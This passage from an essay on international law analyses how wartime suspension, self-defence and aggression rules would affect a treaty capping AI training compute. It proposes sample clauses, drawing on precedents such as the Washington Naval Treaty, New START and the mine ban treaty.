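| A, which struck | May suspend what hinders its defence, if the strike was also necessary and proportionate | Has no right under Article 14. If the Security Council finds aggression, A may not suspend the treaty to its own benefit |
| B, which trained the model | Has no right under Article 14, because it may not claim self-defence against lawful self-defence | May suspend what hinders its defence |

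Under present law, the outcome in the right-hand column is much more likely, and it leaves the party that tried to enforce the limits worse off. Resolution 3314 lists bombardment as an act of aggression, and A used force first. B may turn away A's inspectors because their reports could guide the next raid. If the Security Council finds that A committed aggression, A must still give B's inspectors access to its own data centres. A has also lost the means of checking whether its strike ended the training.

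B's training run was a breach before the strike and remains one. To suspend the cap, B would have to show that the cap blocks a measure it needs for its defence. B began training the larger model before anyone had attacked it, which weakens any claim that it needs the model to repel further raids.

Even if B was planning an armed attack that A was entitled to forestall, that would not make B an aggressor under Article 15, because the definition of aggression requires the use of armed force and training a model uses none. The bar in Article 15 would apply to B only if B then used force in a way that amounted to aggression, for example by bombing A's cities in return.

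The bar on A is also less certain than the table suggests. The Council may decide that other circumstances, possibly including B's breach, outweigh the first use of force. It may also condemn the strike without calling it aggression. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, Article 15 requires a determination that the state is an aggressor. Resolution 487 made no such determination, so Article 15 would probably not have stopped Israel from suspending a treaty in 1981. A permanent member could also veto the finding, so the enforcers most exposed to Article 15 are smaller states.

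B's breach gives A a better basis for suspension. If the breach was material, A could suspend the treaty towards B without claiming self-defence, and Article 15 would not prevent it. A would be wise to give notice of the suspension before sending aircraft. But suspending the cap on this ground would also free B from its obligation to A to observe it, which A is unlikely to want. A would do better to suspend only inspections of its own sites and leave the cap in place.

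### A clause that authorizes force

The draft by Scher and colleagues tries to avoid this outcome by having the parties agree in advance that a proper strike is not aggression. But the ban on force is a Charter obligation, so under Article 103 it prevails over such a clause. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention also voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm when concluded. Citing Article 51 in the clause does not solve the problem, because a group of states cannot widen the right of self-defence against the Charter's other members, and the group's definition of aggression would not bind the Security Council. Resolution 3314 also provides that no consideration of any kind, political, economic or military, may justify aggression.

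Consent offers a better argument. Corn and Jensen list it first among the exceptions to the ban on force, since a government may invite foreign troops onto its territory. If B had agreed that other parties could disable an illegal training run, A could argue that B had permitted its strike. States have made comparable promises. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus reserved to Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to "take action" to restore the island's constitutional order, and Turkey relied on it when it invaded in 1974. Whether "action" included force is still in dispute. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but the Union's assembly makes that decision, not a single neighbour.

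B will probably object when the aircraft arrive, and lawyers disagree about whether its earlier consent would still count. In *Congo v. Uganda*, the ICJ held that Congo could withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops without any particular formality, though a treaty promise may be harder to withdraw. Consent to a milder measure would be safer. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches that would let the United States and China shut off each other's chips. Using a switch that B had agreed to install would be much easier to defend than an air strike.

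If B's consent is valid, the strike is not an armed attack, B has no right to suspend under Article 14, and A is not an aggressor. The dispute is then about whether A had credible evidence and used no more force than necessary. The draft leaves that question to its Executive Council, which approves challenge inspections by consensus. If the Council reviewed strikes the same way, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself, much as they can on the Security Council. If the consent is invalid, the parties are in the same position as they would be without the clause, except that A has bombed B believing the treaty allowed it.

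The clause is weakest against states outside the treaty, because a treaty cannot take rights from a state that has not agreed to it. The draft nevertheless permits action against non-parties, including former members. A withdrawing state must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. If it refuses and starts training once the year is up, it can argue that its consent ended with its membership, and a state that wants to bomb it will have to show that an armed attack is imminent.

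## Treaty clauses that could contain disputed suspensions

Published proposals for AI treaties deal in detail with states that break the limits or refuse to join, but contain little about war between the parties. The articles on disputes, force and withdrawal in the draft by Scher and colleagues do not address suspension, or a war that two parties fight for reasons unrelated to AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains in its *Summary* (2026) that the draft seeks to avert military conflict through verification, amendment, dispute settlement and orderly withdrawal. None of those procedures determines what happens to the limits if war breaks out anyway. War would immediately make one of the draft's promises harder to keep. Each party undertakes not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means that the others use to check compliance, but in a war the same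 satellites could help the enemy find targets.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He notes the wartime rule in the nuclear weapons ban and Russia's suspension of New START, but his recommendation does not address war or suspension. He would include a right to withdraw, but only because a state outside the agreement might catch up with its members.

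Older and simpler drafts do no more to contain disputed suspensions. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) lets a party leave on six months' notice for "extraordinary events", and its article on dispute settlement has a heading but no text. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires twelve months' notice to withdraw under Article XV. The draft is offered as an illustration and disclaims expertise in international law.

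Drafters could fill most of these gaps, because Article 4 of the 2011 articles gives priority to a treaty's own provisions on armed conflict. The International Law Commission called writing such provisions "a practice worth encouraging". The sample clauses below are invented additions to the model treaty, but most adapt provisions that states have already signed.

### Keeping the limits in force

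The most direct option is a statement that war does not affect the core limits:

> The limits on training and on automated AI research continue to apply in armed conflict, including between parties at war with each other and for a party acting in self-defence.

This would settle the argument under Articles 5 and 6 over whether the parties meant the cap to apply in wartime. It would also weaken a claim under Article 14, which does not prevail over "treaty provisions that are designed to apply in armed conflict". The ILC named the Geneva Conventions only as an example, so other treaties can qualify. The specimen clause mentions self-defence expressly because an opponent could reply that the ILC was thinking of rules on how armies fight.

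The 1785 treaty between Prussia and the United States is an early precedent, because it rejected in advance "the pretence that war dissolves all treaties". Such a clause can make agreement harder to reach, because a government that fears attack may refuse to sign or may demand a higher cap to leave room for its defence. A higher cap gives everyone less protection in peacetime.

The model treaty also lets A or B leave on six months' notice in the middle of a war, whoever started it. A second clause could delay the exit:

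> A withdrawal takes effect twelve months after notice or, if the withdrawing party is then in an armed conflict with another party, when that conflict ends.

The mine ban treaty, the nuclear weapons ban treaty and the Geneva Conventions all delay a state's withdrawal while it is in an armed conflict. Because any armed conflict triggers the delay, a great power that is often fighting somewhere might never be free to leave. The specimen clause delays withdrawal only during conflicts between parties, which makes it easier for such a power to accept.

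The clause would not stop a government that plans a war more than a year ahead and gives notice of withdrawal first. It could also push a state that cannot leave the treaty to suspend it instead, as happened with Ukraine. The treaty therefore needs rules on suspension as well.

### Suspending less, and for a shorter time

The treaty could replace the argument about what is "incompatible" with self-defence by a list:

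> In armed conflict a party may suspend only inspections within 100 kilometres of the fighting, inspections by its enemy's nationals, and reports of new data centre locations.

These are roughly the obligations a defender could suspend on the blocked-measure reading. Article 11's separability rule is no obstacle, because it does not apply if "the treaty otherwise provides".

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the battleships of five powers, had a clause of this type. Under Article XXII, a power in a war that "in its opinion" affected its naval defence could suspend the treaty until hostilities ended, after notifying the others. It could not suspend Article XIII, which barred it from turning ships marked for scrapping back into warships, or Article XVII, which barred it from using warships that its yards were building for other countries. So a power at war could suspend the main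 limits but not these two side promises. An AI treaty would need to do the opposite and keep its main limits in force. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights is a better model in that respect, because it lets a state at war set aside many rights so far as the situation strictly requires, but never the bans on torture and slavery.

A fixed list will miss some dangers. For example, drones may make an inspection 300 kilometres from the front as dangerous as one nearby. The parties would need a quick way to revise the list, but each revision would reopen negotiations. Scher and colleagues would let a technical body change definitions and methods unless the treaty's Executive Council vetoes the change. The list could be revised the same way.

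Even a justified suspension of inspections leaves a gap in the record of what the chips did. A third clause could narrow it:

> During any suspension, each party shall keep sealed monitoring devices running in its registered data centres and store the encrypted records on site until inspections resume.

Because the records would stay on site, an enemy could not use them to find targets. The owner and a neutral state could each hold half of the decryption key, so neither could read the records alone.

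Iran and the IAEA tried something similar in February 2021, when Iran cut back its cooperation. The Agency's cameras kept recording at some sites, and Iran held the recordings, promising to hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions. The United States did not, and in June 2022 Iran ordered the removal of 27 cameras. A state that keeps the recordings can bargain with them or destroy them, and in a war it can claim a bomb destroyed them. A also can't learn anything about B's training from sealed records until the war is over. A device that sent one signal a day, confirming only that a site had stayed under the cap, would reassure A sooner, but B's army would want to be certain it sent nothing else.

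Suspensions also need an end date, because the 2011 articles leave it unclear when a treaty suspended in self-defence resumes:

> A suspension ends after 30 days unless the suspending party renews it with fresh reasons, and it ends no later than 30 days after the fighting stops.

Under the 1936 London Naval Treaty, the parties were to "consult together" after a war and fix a date for the suspended obligations to resume. The treaty was due to expire at the end of 1942, before the Second World War ended. An AI treaty with Finke's five-year term could also expire during a suspension, unless it extended the term by the length of the suspension.

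The UN sanctions on Iran are a stronger precedent for automatic resumption. Under a 2015 Security Council resolution, they would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China rejected the result, so an automatic rule does not guarantee that every state will accept the outcome. Under such a rule, a government under bombardment could also lose a valid suspension by missing a deadline. And 30 days would be far too long for the cap itself, because a state with a million chips could finish a forbidden training run in that time.

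### Keeping the attacker bound

Under Article 72 of the Vienna Convention, the parties can agree to change the ordinary rule that a suspension releases both sides:

> A party that suspends an obligation releases only itself. Every other party still owes that obligation to all parties, including the one that suspended it.

If A stopped inspections near the front, B would still have to admit inspectors from A, C and D, even if nobody had decided that B was an aggressor. To stop admitting them, B would have to send its own notice and justify it.

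The 1949 Geneva Conventions made a similar change to the law of war. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare applied only if every state in the war was a party, so a single non-party could release all the others. Under the Geneva Conventions, the parties remain bound to one another even if a non-party is also fighting.

The clause has a serious weakness when the claim of self-defence is false. If B attacks, calls itself the victim and suspends first, A is still bound until it sends its own notice. Governments also accept one-sided duties more readily for the treatment of prisoners than for inspections, which they regard as an exchange. The clause would be much safer if someone could test each notice quickly.

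### A decision within days

A standing panel could do this without ruling on who started the war:

> Within five days of a notice of suspension, a standing panel shall decide whether the obligation is incompatible with the notifying party's defence, assuming for that purpose that its claim of self-defence is sound.

If A and B both send suspension notices, the panel assesses each notice as if its sender were the victim. It would probably let both states stop inspections near the front. If the treaty allowed the cap on model size to be suspended, each state would first have to name a defensive task that no permitted model could do. A state that lied about being attacked would gain some secrecy for its troops but not a larger model. The cap should stay in force until the panel rules, though inspections in a combat zone could stop at once.

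An aggressor would still get some undeserved relief, so the panel's ruling should leave a later court free to find that the suspension was unlawful. A defender would also have to show outsiders what it planned to do and why its existing models were inadequate, and some governments would rather accept an unfavourable ruling than disclose that.

States have accepted short deadlines in existing bodies, though mostly for decisions about inspections. The table compares the time the rules allow with what happened.

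| Body | Decision | Time allowed | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention's Executive Council | Whether to stop a challenge inspection | 12 hours | No party requested one in the first 25 years |
| Nuclear test ban treaty's Executive Council | Whether to approve an on-site inspection | 96 hours | The treaty is not in force |
| International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea | Whether a state must release a detained ship | Hearing within 15 days, judgment within 14 more | 21 days in its first case, in 1997 |
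| IAEA board | Whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement | No fixed limit | About 7 weeks for North Korea in 1993, about 3 years for Iran from 2002 |
| Mine ban's meeting of the parties | How to respond to Ukraine's suspension | No fixed limit | More than 4 months |
| New START's bilateral commission | How to resolve compliance questions, by agreement | At least two sessions a year | No sessions after 2021 |

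The fastest rules are untested, but the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has shown that judges can decide a narrow question in three weeks. That would be just in time for a 29-day training run but too late for a 12-day one.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also sets deadlines, giving a state accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long. They hope these deadlines are short enough for parties to wait for a ruling before using force. But the draft sets no deadline for the Executive Council's ruling. The treaty's first members would be the United States and China, so in a war between them the Council would consist of the belligerents.

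A court could work alongside the panel:

> Any party may bring a dispute about a suspension to the International Court of Justice, whose jurisdiction continues during the suspension.

A clause giving the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes would provide the judge that the model treaty lacks. Ukraine used a comparable clause in the Genocide Convention to get a quick interim order in 2022. The United States and China exempted themselves from that clause when they joined the convention, and they would probably want the same exemption here. The treaty could forbid exemptions, but then the two countries whose membership matters most might not join. Since final judgments take years, the court would be more useful for deciding compensation after a war than for preserving the cap during it.

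The last option is to let the states at peace decide:

> The parties not involved in the conflict may end a suspension by a two-thirds vote.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for a limited version of such a vote. When its Executive Council decides whether to stop a challenge inspection, neither the state that requested it nor the state facing it takes part. A vote needs no judge and could be held by letter within days. In the model treaty, however, C is fighting on A's side, so D would be the only voter and both sides would put pressure on it. In a treaty with sixty parties, trade and alliances could outweigh the facts, as they can in the General Assembly. The panel is the better first step, with a vote available to overrule it.

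### Renouncing a means of self-defence

Under the clause that keeps the cap in force, A promises not to train a larger model even if it is attacked and a larger model would help. A's lawyers might later argue that no state can make that promise, because Article 51 of the UN Charter calls self-defence an "inherent right".

Article 51 of the UN Charter provides that "nothing in the present Charter shall impair" the right of self-defence. This wording restricts the Charter and does not mention other treaties, so it counts against the argument that Article 51 overrides the clause. Article 103 does not help A either, because it gives priority only to Charter obligations, though it would let the Security Council override the clause.

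A would have a better argument if self-defence were a peremptory norm, because a treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void. In 2006 an ILC study group included the right of self-defence among the most frequently cited candidates for that status. The ILC's list of peremptory norms, adopted in 2022, omits it, but the list is not exhaustive.

State practice also supports the view that a state can validly give up a means of defence by treaty. More than 180 states have promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, and some of them have nuclear-armed enemies. Parties to the chemical and biological weapons conventions may not keep those weapons even to retaliate in kind. Few lawyers would call these promises void. A state that makes them keeps the right to defend itself by other means.

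In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ did not believe that environmental treaties were meant to "deprive a State of the exercise of its right of self-defence". It could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. A tribunal is therefore unlikely to read general wording as a waiver of self-defence, and drafters who want a waiver should write it plainly. Hollis argued in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025) that the phrase "never under any circumstances" in the mine ban treaty appears to rule out even a plea of necessity.

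The more a treaty takes away from a state, the harder it is to describe as only a limit on means. A cap on training lets A keep its army and every model it already has. But later training also counts towards the cap, so if A has used its full allowance on the model that runs its air defences, it could not lawfully retrain that model to recognize a new type of drone. The parties could reduce the pressure to suspend the treaty by allowing another 10^25 operations, one per cent of the cap, for adapting an existing model during a war.

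Ukraine suspended the mine ban treaty despite wording about as strong as drafters can write, so even a valid waiver may fail in practice. But Russia had never joined that treaty. Under the model treaty, A would give up larger models in return for the same promise from B, so it would have more reason than Ukraine did to keep its promise while B appeared to be keeping its own. If B broke the cap, A could still suspend it for material breach under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention. The parties could exclude that right too, but few governments would sign a treaty that bound them to the cap after their enemy had openly exceeded it.
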